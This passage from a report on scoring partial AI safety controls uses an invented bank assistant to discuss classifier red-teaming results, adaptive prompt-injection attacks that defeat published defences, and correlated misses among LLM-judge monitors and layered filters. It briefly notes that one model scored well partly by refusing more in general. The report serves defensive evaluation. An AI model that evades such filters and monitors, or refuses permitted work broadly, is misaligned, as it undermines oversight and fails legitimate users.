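The bound depends on the attempts being independent. If testers write 30 attacks and run each one ten times, they learn little about other attacks from the repeats. They have only 30 independent trials, so the upper bound is about 10%. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), which tests a defence for agents that use software tools, accounts for this. Its 70 runs under each condition came from only 14 tasks, so it treats the tasks as the sample when calculating confidence intervals.

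### Four ways to measure an attack

A red-team report can give the success rate per attempt, the chance of success within a fixed number of attempts, the effort or cost of the first success, or the severity of what the attacker obtained. The table applies all four measures to the bank's filter, assuming the true success rate with the filter is 1%, the highest rate consistent with the test results. The money lost per fraud is also an invented figure.

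| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 20% | 1% | 95% lower |
| Success within 100 attempts | Almost 100% | 63% | 37% lower |
| Average number of attempts to first success | 5 | 100 | 20 times more |
| Average loss per successful fraud | £2,000 | £2,000 | None |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99^100, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds. A filter that works very well against a single attempt is therefore weak against someone who can try many times. In the first case, 1 of the 20 frauds on this route would remain, but if every fraudster made 100 attempts, about 13 would. The assessor must choose a number of attempts that matches real use. If the bank locked an account after five failed attempts, the chance of success would be about 5%.

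Two reports may use different measures without making this clear. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that compared two methods of attack and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The study had generated 392 responses to each request for the first method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but had generated only one for the second. The same mistake could make a useless control look effective. If single attempts succeed 20% of the time, the best of ten succeeds 89% of the time. An assessor who used the best of ten without the control and single attempts with it would find a reduction of 78%.

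The formula for repeated attempts can also mislead when some requests are easier to get through than others. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance on each attempt, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. It could also mean that one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, so repeating a request makes no difference. In experiments on older models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at most settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts varied much more. Testing repeated attempts directly is safer than calculating their success rate from an average.

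Effort is a useful measure when attackers have limited time or money. If a safeguard cut GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy to 1% per run, and each run still cost $168, the first success would cost about $16,800 on average. This might deter a lone criminal but not a government. The same control can therefore deserve different credit against different attackers, so the report should specify which attackers the credit applies to.

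A graded scale of severity can show progress that doesn't appear in a count of full successes. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an earlier 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished, so its success rate was zero. Similarly, a control that stops an attack at step 31 gets the same binary score as one that stops it at step 2, although an attacker would need only a small improvement to get past the control at step 31.

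Severity estimates require enough successful attacks to grade. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a test of filters against prompt injection, gives no severity figure for cases where the filter missed fewer than ten attacks. A very good control may therefore leave too few failures to estimate their severity.

### Four filters compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four generations of filters that the AI company Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid red-teamers looked for a single method to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The team counted a serious weakness if a method got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The confidence intervals in the table come from the counts and assume that the attempts were independent.

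| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, costly filter for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
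| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest rate of weaknesses, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust. But all the intervals overlap, and one more discovery would have doubled the production system's rate. The comparison is also imperfect because the filters protected different models and the team changed the questions and payments between rounds.

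The ranking also depends on the measure. The second and third systems have almost the same rate of weaknesses. The second looks better on time, because its weaknesses took longer to find on average than the third's 33 hours. The third looks better on severity, because no attack on it in the paid programme got all eight answers in detail similar to an unprotected model's, whereas one attack on the second got all eight at half that detail, after 100 hours of work. The production system's only weakness took 30 hours to find, which is less than the third system's average but longer than the first discovery took in each of the other systems.

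Expert testers outside the paid programme broke the third system completely, using considerable effort and automated tools. An assessor should therefore credit it with protection only against attackers about as skilled as the programme's red-teamers.

### Counting wrongly refused requests

A filter that blocks every request stops every attack, so an evaluation of effectiveness should also measure how many legitimate requests the control blocks. *COHORT* counts a change as successful only if it disrupts the attack and leaves legitimate connections working.

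Sharma and colleagues' evaluation of Anthropic's first filters is among the most detailed. The team built a set of attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons, and held back 5,681 that used techniques absent from the filters' training. The filters cut the success rate of the held-back attempts by at least 94%, from 86% against a model with only its ordinary safety training to less than 5%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased computation by 23.7%.

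The starting rate was high partly because the team had removed attempts that failed even against a model with no safety training. On a sample of queries from its human red-teamers, the starting rate was only about 14%, and an earlier version of the filters cut it to 0.5%. Those red-teamers had often reworded the questions to get past the filters, which the team thinks made their attempts less likely to produce anything harmful. Effectiveness was at least 94% on both sets, but the fall in percentage points was about six times as large on the first set.

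The headline results of this evaluation also come from two systems. An estimated 183 active red-teamers spent over 3,000 hours attacking the early version. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions even at half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine answered more than six questions at that level, but none answered more than five in full detail. This early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. The low refusal rate belongs to a later version that the red-teamers did not attack. An assessor who combined the early version's red-teaming results with the later version's refusal rate would be crediting a system that nobody had tested.

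The evaluation also shows why testers should attack the complete product. One reported attack seemed to defeat the filters entirely, but it worked because of a software fault that let some text through. A real attacker would have got that text even though a filter had flagged it.

*Influence Is Not Authority* reports a larger loss of useful results for ordinary users. Its defence cut unauthorised outcomes from 17 to 2 in 70 attacked runs, an effectiveness of 88%. Useful results fell from 46 to 39 in 70 runs without an attack but rose from 40 to 46 in the attacked runs, so whether the defence helps users overall depends on how often attacks occur. At a bank, where nearly every customer is genuine, the loss in useful results would outweigh the gain.

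Even a very small test can show which kinds of side effects to look for. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a pilot in which attacks on an unprotected agent took effect in 7 of 14 runs. None took effect when the agent ran in a sandbox, but the sandbox also blocked both legitimate uploads in the test. Having no successful attacks in 14 runs rules out only success rates above about 19%, and according to the paper, the attack runs do not establish a general rate.

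A small percentage of wrong refusals can still affect many people. If the bank's assistant handled a million genuine requests a year, a refusal rate of 0.38% would mean 3,800 wrong refusals in return for stopping 20 frauds. The refusals may also fall mostly on one group. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' effect was more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions than on traffic in general. Wrong refusals don't change how effective a control is, but they should be reported alongside its effectiveness, because a developer can often raise effectiveness by refusing more.

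### Why fixed tests flatter a control

Most of these figures come from attacks written before the attacker had encountered the control. Real attackers can see when an attempt fails and revise it. A developer may also have trained the control on the public attacks the tester uses, or on similar ones.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks that they adapted to each one and put considerable resources into improving. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

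The gap isn't always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. The average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. Some of the defences that looked best on fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. Because the error varies so much between defences, it is hard to correct results from fixed attacks by a standard amount.

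*AutoDojo* found a few cases, mostly with weak defences, in which its adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one. An assessor should therefore run both and use the higher success rate.

A result can go out of date when the developer updates the model, even if the attacks stay the same. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran matched attacks on successive models. The attack success rate fell from 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on a minor update. Fable 5 did well against some attacks largely because it refused to engage. A low success rate can therefore come from a model that refuses more in general, and the next version may refuse less.

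For accidents, a fixed sample is usually appropriate if it resembles ordinary use. Nobody is trying to defeat the bank's confirmation step, so a few hundred realistic payment requests are a reasonable test. For fraud, the bank should pay skilled testers to attack the filter, tell them how it works and let them learn from each failure. Suppose they raised their success rate with the filter from zero to 5%, while attempts without it still succeeded 20% of the time. The filter would then be 75% effective on that route and let through 5 frauds a year, the number the bank considered when choosing its safety margin. With the 10 from the other routes, which attackers might now use more, the total would be 15, and the bank would fail to meet its limit.

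## Combining controls and sub-risks into one residual risk

Once the bank has measured each control, it can estimate how much risk they leave when they work together. For accidental harms the estimate is a sum over the sub-risks:

residual risk = sum of [original risk × (1 − effectiveness)]

The table applies this formula to the figures the bank assumed at the start, when its filter closed the largest fraud route completely.

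| Sub-risk | Original risk | Effectiveness | Residual risk | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mistaken payments | 40 | 90% | 4 | 10 | Pass |
| B: accidental disclosures | 30 | 0% | 30 | 10 | Fail |
| C: frauds | 30 | 67% | 10 | 10 | Pass |
| Total | 100 | 56% | 44 | 20 | Fail |

The controls cover 70% of the original risk and remove 80% of what they cover, so they reduce the overall risk by 56% (70% × 80%).

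If some harms are worse than others, the assessor multiplies each expected number of events by its average loss before adding. Each event must also belong to only one sub-risk. Otherwise, a payment to the wrong person that reveals the customer's account number would count under both A and B. One control must not weaken another, either. Customers who hear about the new fraud filter may read the confirmation screen less carefully. If the screen's effectiveness fell from 90% to 80%, there would be 4 more mistaken payments a year.

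### When attackers change route

The sum treats the 20 frauds on the closed route as gone. This is reasonable for accidents, because a customer who stops a mistaken payment doesn't look for another way to make it, but a fraudster who is blocked does look for another route. Suppose 90% of the blocked fraud attempts succeed by one of the two routes the filter leaves open. The filter still blocks what it blocked before, but 18 of the 20 frauds come back, so C rises from 10 to 28 and the total rises from 44 to 62. The overall reduction falls from 56% to 38%, and C no longer passes its own limit.

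| Share of blocked frauds that succeed elsewhere | C | Total | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 44 | 56% |
| 25% | 15 | 49 | 51% |
| 50% | 20 | 54 | 46% |
| 90% | 28 | 62 | 38% |
| 100% | 30 | 64 | 36% |

In the last row, the filter contributes nothing to the reduction, which comes entirely from the confirmation step. Switching also makes the quality of the filter matter less. If skilled attackers got 5 of the 20 frauds past it and 90% of the other 15 came back by other routes, C would be 28.5 instead of 28. Perfecting this filter could cost the bank a great deal and would prevent only one fraud every two years.

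*Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) cites studies that consistently find that terrorists also replace well-protected targets with weaker ones. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) models where to place defensive assets. In its model, the size of the shift depends on the chance that a rational attacker observes the defences, and an attacker who chooses at random doesn't shift at all. A fraudster learns about the bank's filter when it blocks him, so the bank should assume he knows about it.

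Risk analysts disagree about how well ordinary methods handle this. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods built for engineered systems are unjustified in general for terrorism, because terrorists research their options before choosing one. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) report in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* that a committee of the US National Research Council had raised a similar objection to event trees, which assign a probability to each branch of a sequence of events. According to Rios and Rios Insua, Ezell and colleagues defend the traditional methods.

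The objection is strongest when attackers are few and capable, since one attacker's change of plan can then change the whole estimate. It is weaker for a bank with many small frauds, which can add a term for switching and check the result against its own records. Even so, the bank should calculate the residual risk for several shares, as in the table, and see whether the verdict changes. Here any switching makes C fail, because its estimate was already at the limit.

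### Evidence from card fraud

Banks have already tested this at large scale with payment cards. A card's chip creates a unique code for each transaction, which makes a copied card almost useless. The chip was meant to stop counterfeiting, and many countries added a PIN to prevent the use of lost or stolen cards (Kansas City Fed, 2025). Neither helps much when a criminal types a stolen card number into a website.

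The Paypers' *Europe registers post-EMV fraud spike* (2015) reports that after Europe adopted chip and PIN, fraud in the latest year of data fell by 13.7% at cash machines and 7.9% at shop terminals, but fraud without a physical card rose by 20.6% and total fraud rose by 8%. By 2019, according to the European Central Bank, fraud without a physical card made up 80% of the value of all card fraud.

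These figures suggest switching but don't prove it. An article in American Banker attributes the rise to the growth of online shopping and to data breaches, and argues that it would have happened even without chip cards. The ECB's figures are compatible with this explanation, since partial data suggest that online card fraud grew considerably more slowly than online card payments in 2019. To measure switching, an analyst has to compare fraud on the open routes with an estimate of what it would have been without the control, not just with its level before the control.

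In Britain, losses on lost or stolen cards rose from £44.2 million in 2010 to £92.5 million in 2017, although the PIN was supposed to prevent such losses (Atlanta Fed, 2019). Face-to-face card fraud still remained low overall because counterfeiting had fallen so far. An assessor would have needed to count both kinds of fraud, since looking only at stolen cards would have understated the benefit of chip and PIN and looking only at counterfeits would have overstated it.

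### What a partial control can still earn against attackers

A control that leaves other routes open can still reduce harm if those routes are worse for the attacker, most simply because they cost more. If a fraud brings in £2,000 and the remaining routes cost an extra £500 in effort, most fraudsters will switch to them. If the extra effort costs £2,500, fraudsters motivated by money will stop. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk models that estimate how far AI lowers an attacker's costs at the bottlenecks of an attack. An assessor could use the same kind of model to estimate how far a control raises those costs.

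The remaining routes may also require more skill. If half of the bank's fraudsters couldn't use them, and the others switched with 90% success, 9 of the 20 frauds would come back. C would be 19 and the total 53.

Detection can help too, because each blocked attempt is a warning. Suppose bank staff freeze the account after a blocked attempt, which prevents two thirds of the frauds that would have returned. Then 6 return instead of 18, C is 16 and the total is 50. The credit for this reduction belongs to the filter and the staff together. If nobody reads the warnings, the total goes back to 62.

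None of these effects shows up in a test that sends the same attacks to one filter. The bank would have to let its testers choose any route, and record what they try after a failure and the time, effort and money they spend on it.

### Layered controls and shared causes of failure

So far each sub-risk has had at most one control. Developers often put several on the same route, and they usually justify this by multiplying the controls' miss rates. Suppose an input filter, which checks what reaches the assistant, misses 10% of attacks, and an output filter, which checks the payments the assistant proposes, also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, an attack gets past both 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Multiplying the miss rates shows how much a layer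 reduces the risk, but only when the layers' failures are independent.

Now suppose that a fifth of each filter's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as an attack written in a language that neither handles well. This accounts for 2% of all attacks. Each filter misses another 8% for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time. The joint miss rate is therefore

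0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6%.

Out of 1,000 attacks, 26 get through instead of 10. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of failures, here 20%, the *beta factor*. Adding a third filter with the same weakness would only lower the rate from 2.6% to 2.05%, and no number of them could bring it below 2%. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in ten billion times if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. From a theoretical comparison of seven techniques for making AI systems safe, they tentatively conclude that many ways of failing are common to several of them.

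An assessor who knows how strongly two filters' failures correlate can use a more general formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) give in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses on the same inputs. For the bank's two filters, a joint miss rate of 2.6% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.18.

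Real correlations can be much higher. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested controls that approve or block the actions an AI agent proposes, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed. Pairing a judge with a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the rules and a judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Yang cautions that this doesn't establish independence, and that the two judges may miss the same actions partly because some cases are hard for everybody.

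Pairing judges from different companies gave no clear advantage. This fits with research described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), in which programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability by less than half as much as expected.

Yang's results also show why an assessor can't tell how much a layer adds from how well it performs on its own. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that the judges had missed. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of the dangerous actions still caught a few that the judges had missed. Working differently from the judges isn't enough either, since the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions on cloud-computing tasks and others that they didn't cover.

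Nobody in Yang's test was trying to defeat the controls, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers. Their best safeguard, a model that screens prompts and answers, let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another, even though the second attacker had a thirtieth of the first's search budget. They also found that estimates combined from separate tests of each layer understated what got through the whole stack. The safest course is to attack the assembled system and use the separate figures only to find which layer needs work.

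Wrong refusals also add up across layers, because a genuine request has to pass every one. Two filters that each refuse 1% of genuine requests will together refuse up to 2%.

### When process engineers credit a layer

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots have used *layers of protection analysis* (LOPA) for this problem for decades. They start with one cause of an accident, estimate how often it occurs, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each protection fails when needed. Then they add the results for all the causes.

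*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a draft international standard. A reactor can overheat and start a fire if it loses its cooling water, which the engineers expect once in ten years. With all the protections in place, they estimate one fire from this cause in a billion years. The reactor can also overheat if the loop that controls its steam supply fails, again about once in ten years. That loop is one of the protections, so one fewer is available when it fails, and the estimated fire frequency is ten times higher. The steam loop failure therefore accounts for ten elevenths of the total fire frequency from the two causes.

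Engineers count a safety measure as a layer only if it meets certain conditions. The draft standard requires a layer to reduce the risk at least tenfold and to be available at least 90% of the time. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, requires a layer to be effective, independent and auditable. The table checks a typical AI filter against these conditions.

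| Condition | What engineers require | Does an AI filter meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least a tenfold reduction | Often on fixed attacks, rarely on adapted ones |
| Availability | Works at least 90% of the time | Usually |
| Specificity | Designed for one hazardous event | Yes for a fraud filter, doubtful for a general content filter |
| Effectiveness | Detects the danger, decides what to do and acts in time | Yes if it blocks, no if it only raises a flag |
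| Independence | Shares no component with another layer or with the cause | Doubtful if both layers are language models |
| Auditability | Regular tests confirm that it still works | Possible, but each model update requires new tests |

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Under the simplest version of the British rules, two protections that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one. By analogy, two filters built on the same language model should count as one, and so should a filter and an assistant that share a model if the model's own mistake causes the incident. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) adds that engineers can no longer assume a plant's control and safety systems are independent once they consider cyberattacks. An HSE presentation (2016) warns that the method suits complex systems poorly because many of their failures depend on one another.

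At 90%, the bank's confirmation step just achieves a tenfold reduction, but it isn't independent of every mistake it is meant to catch. Some mistaken payments begin with a customer who names the wrong person, and the same customer then has to confirm the payment. Similarly, under the British guidance, if an operator fails to stop filling a tank in time, engineers may be unable to count that operator's response to a later alarm. The bank should credit the step in full only for mistakes the assistant makes.

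Under the guidance, a control that detects danger without stopping it is a "partial" layer, which engineers may treat as an improvement to another layer but can't count separately. Yang faced the same question of how to count a control when a judge sent an action to a human for review instead of blocking it. Counting these referrals as catches gave one judge a miss rate of 1.4%, and counting them as misses gave it 9.8%. The right figure depends on whether a human reviewer is there and does the job. The draft standard puts a trained person's failure rate at 1% without stress but 50% to 100% under stress, so a hurried reviewer falls far short of reducing risk tenfold.

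A control's speed also matters. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety work at the particle-physics laboratory CERN, points out that even a reliable, independent barrier is useless if it responds after the harm is irreversible. For example, a monitor that reviews the bank's payments overnight can't retrieve money that has already left the country.

Filters against accidents can plausibly meet all these conditions, particularly if one layer is a set of fixed rules and another is a language model. Few filters would reduce risk enough to qualify against attackers who adapt, and even fewer could be shown to be independent. An assessor could also apply the guidance's rule that an instrument-based protection gets credit for at most a tenfold risk reduction if it doesn't comply with the relevant standard. A developer who claimed 99% effectiveness for each of two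 filters would then get credit for at most a hundredfold reduction from the pair, instead of the ten-thousandfold reduction obtained by multiplying the two claims.

However, the tenfold minimum would be too strict for many AI controls. Three independent controls that each stop 60% of accidents would together stop 94%, yet none would qualify as a layer on its own. If an assessor has good evidence on how the controls work together, it makes more sense to credit the tested combination than to give all three no credit.

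### Dividing the credit between two filters

Developers and managers often want to know how much each control contributed, but there may be no single answer. Suppose the risk starts at 100 points and the two independent filters each miss 10%. Together they remove 99 points. If the assessor counts the input filter first, it removes 90 points and the output filter removes 9 of the remaining 10. If the assessor counts the output filter first, the two numbers are swapped. Adding what each filter would remove on its own gives 180 points, more than the original 100.

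The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, settles this by averaging a control's contribution over every possible order. Each filter gets (90 + 9) ÷ 2 = 49.5 points, for a total of 99. If the output filter stopped only 50% of attacks, the pair would remove 95 points, and the input filter would get 67.5 and the output filter 27.5.

Which figure is useful depends on the decision:

| Decision | Figure to use for the two equal filters |
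|---|---|
| Does the system meet its goal? | 99 points, the joint reduction |
| Should the bank add a second filter, or keep paying for it? | 9 points, what it adds to the other |
| How much protection remains if the other filter fails? | 90 points, what one filter does alone |
| How should two teams share the credit or the cost? | 49.5 points each |

A second filter would remove 9 points, or about 7.4 if a fifth of the misses share a cause. Using 90 points to decide whether to buy it is probably the most common mistake, and the Shapley value would mislead here too. An auditor can reach a verdict without dividing the credit.

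Engineers partly avoid the problem by counting risk reduction in factors of ten. Each filter cuts the remaining risk tenfold in either order, so each gets the same credit. This is convenient for independent layers, but it obscures the difference in harm prevented, which is 90 points for the first filter and only 9 for the second.

When attackers switch routes, the order has the opposite effect. Suppose the bank closes all three fraud routes with separate controls, and 90% of blocked frauds return through another route as long as any is open, but none return once all are closed. Closing the largest route first prevents 2 frauds a year, while closing it last prevents 29. Its Shapley value is 11 of the 30 frauds, and the two smaller routes get 9.6 and 9.4, although they originally accounted for only 6 and 4. A control that looks almost worthless today may therefore be necessary for a plan that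 works. The bank should use its actual residual risk until the plan is finished, and only then credit the whole plan.

### Quantitative models of AI misuse

The bank knows roughly how many frauds it would suffer without controls. For rarer and larger harms, analysts have to build that starting figure from its parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

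yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team first used published data and the advice of security specialists to estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. It then asked how the estimates would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two benchmarks of hacking skill. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on small companies, nine human experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed them and revised them. For the other scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five experts. A simulation then drew repeatedly from all the ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

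The AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The team used the Shapley value to divide each change among the four quantities, working with logarithms because the quantities multiply. No single quantity explained the increase across the scenarios. The estimates for current AI are already old, since they date from a time when the best agent completed only 12.5% of one of the benchmarks.

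Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous abilities, so their risk models estimate the risk before safeguards on the AI and don't directly show how much a safeguard would help. But the structure of the risk models shows where a partial control would enter the calculation. If every attack needs a certain step and a control halves its chance of success, the expected damage also halves, provided that attackers don't make more attempts. The effect is smaller if attackers can try two independent techniques and need only one to work. If each has a 50% chance, at least one works 75% of the time. Blocking one technique completely lowers this to 50%, a reduction of a third. If an attacker can try only one of two techniques, whose chances of success are 50% and 45%, blocking the better one reduces the attacker's chance by only a tenth. The 90% in the bank's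 example could arise this way.

The experts disagreed widely. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones did, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. One human expert gave a figure one third of the starting value, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from an AI model that could do harder tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at present. They publish the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult with labels such as "moderate risk".

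On chances of success, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, they were up to 70% lower. The human experts also differed from one another much more on quantities. The team acknowledges that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The difference still matters for scoring controls. An assessor can, with some confidence, credit a filter that lowers the chance of success, at least for a given attacker. But the credit for a control that discourages attackers should come with a wide range, because it depends on the numbers that experts find hardest to estimate.

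## Choosing a scale: pass or fail, three grades, points or risk estimates

The bank has estimated its residual risk at 44 events a year and must decide how to report it. It can report only whether the assistant met the goal, give each sub-risk one of three grades, award points, or publish the estimate. The choice matters most for partial mitigations, because a control that removes half of a risk can get anything from no credit to full marks, depending on the scale. Every scale gives a high score to a control that eliminates a risk and should give a low score to a useless one.

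Suppose the bank grades a sub-risk as met if it is within its limit of 10 events, partly met if a control reduces it but leaves it above the limit, and not met if no control reduces it. It awards 5 points for met, 2 for partly met and none for not met. The table applies all four scales to five sets of controls. It leaves out the safety margin and assumes that blocked fraudsters don't change route.

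| Controls | Pass or fail | Grades for A, B and C | Points out of 15 | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Not met, not met, not met | 0 | 100 |
| Confirmation step and filter (today) | Fail | Met, not met, met | 10 | 44 |
| Today's controls plus masked account numbers | Fail | Met, partly met, met | 12 | 29 |
| Today's controls plus a control that removes two thirds of the leaks | Fail | Met, met, met | 15 | 24 |
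| The same, with the filter extended to the second fraud route | Pass | Met, met, met | 15 | 18 |

The verdict changes only in the last row, although the earlier steps account for 76 of the 82 events that the full plan prevents. The grades show that leaks are the problem and that masking helps, but a control that stopped one leak in 30 would get the same "partly met" as masking, which stops 15. The points give full marks to an assistant that still fails, because they score each sub-risk separately and the bank also limits the total. The estimate distinguishes all five rows but requires measurements, while grades and points can be based on documents and interviews.

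### The case for pass or fail

A yes-or-no limit creates a clear duty. A manager who has to keep leaks to at most 10 a year knows when the work is done, whereas one who has to raise a score from 10 to 12 could meet that target with the control that stops one leak in 30.

Such a limit is also easier to enforce, because a regulator must show that a company broke a rule before penalising it. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large AI developer violates its own safety framework, the policy that sets out how it will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, a regulator would struggle to show that it violated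 its framework by continuing development.

Most importantly, the bank's limits on each sub-risk rule out trade-offs that a points total would allow. Today's assistant has two thirds of the points despite 30 leaks a year, and the bank would approve it if it approved every assistant with at least 10 points.

Critics object that a string of fails hides progress. Defenders of pass-or-fail scoring can reply that the verdict is for deciding whether to release the assistant, and that managers can find the measurements in the full report. This works inside the bank, but it doesn't help a customer who learns only that two competing assistants failed, when one causes 21 events a year and the other 100.

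Any decision to release or withhold a system needs a line somewhere, though critics also call it arbitrary to pass a system at 20 events and fail it at 21. A safety margin keeps systems near the line from passing on an optimistic estimate. The critics' objection is stronger when applied to incentives, because a developer who can't reach the line gains nothing by getting closer to it.

### Smaller questions, middle grades and maturity levels

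Reviewers can keep yes-or-no answers and still show some progress by asking several smaller questions. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, compare this approach with other ways for an outside reviewer to check whether an AI company follows its own framework. (Such a review covers compliance only, not whether the framework is adequate.)

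It takes the least effort to judge each commitment as it stands, for example a promise to seek feedback on a report about a model's capabilities. The reviewer can mark it pass or fail, or choose between compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. Less commonly, the reviewer grades their confidence that the company complies. Homewood and colleagues consider direct grading easy for outsiders to understand but highly open to interpretation.

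The middle grade is the hardest to interpret. "Partially compliant" could mean that the company sought feedback on only one of its two models (a gap in coverage), that it asked too briefly to learn much (a gap in effectiveness), or that the reviewer found only some of the paperwork (a gap in evidence). A middle grade is of little use unless the reviewer states which gap it reflects. Grading confidence separately would at least distinguish missing evidence from poor performance.

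A *control framework* breaks each commitment into objectives, and each objective into controls that a reviewer can check. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is that a model's safety case, the argument that it is safe enough, stays accurate after release. Five controls support it:

- Two named team members monitor the safety case.
- On-call engineers have a procedure for escalating incidents.
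- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- The company reviews its threat model every quarter.
- Staff meet to check the safety case after each release.

The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and marks each one yes or no. If one is missing, the company knows what to fix, which it wouldn't know from a single "fail" for the whole commitment. But having four out of five controls doesn't mean having 80% of the protection, because the missing control may be the only one that would have caught a particular problem. A company could also hold all the required meetings and still overlook that its safety case is out of date. Homewood and colleagues add that a control framework can be expensive to build and too rigid for new risks.

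A *maturity framework* grades the process by which a company keeps a commitment. Homewood and colleagues apply a five-level scale to forecasting when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 1 the company makes few forecasts or none, and at level 2 it repeats them on a regular cycle. At level 3 it makes them consistently and uses them fully in management decisions. At level 4 it also measures their accuracy, and level 5 requires forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters. The company complies once it reaches a target level, often level 3, so a reviewer can report both a grade and a yes-or-no result.

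Maturity levels suit partial work because a company can see its next step. But a mature process can leave a lot of risk. If the bank reviewed its leaks every month, kept perfect records and updated its procedures each year, it could reach a high level and still have 30 leaks a year. Homewood and colleagues warn that the approach is costly and may overemphasise process improvements over single fixes that need no ongoing work. They suggest three packages for companies with different ambitions. The least demanding uses direct grading, and the other two use yes-or-no controls.

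### The case for grades and estimates

Risk estimates are better than pass-or-fail verdicts for choosing the next fix. Added to today's controls, extending the bank's filter would prevent 6 events a year, masking would prevent 15, and the stronger leak control 20. The bank can compare these figures with the cost of each control. A points scale can guide the choice equally well only if its designer chose the points well. The bank's scale gives 2 points for masking and 5 for the stronger leak control, but none for extending the filter, because frauds are already within their limit. Yet the plan in the last row of the table needs that extension to pass.

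Estimates also reward useful work that falls short of a pass. An insurer could charge the bank less for 29 expected events than for 44, and a customer choosing between two assistants that both fail could pick the safer one.

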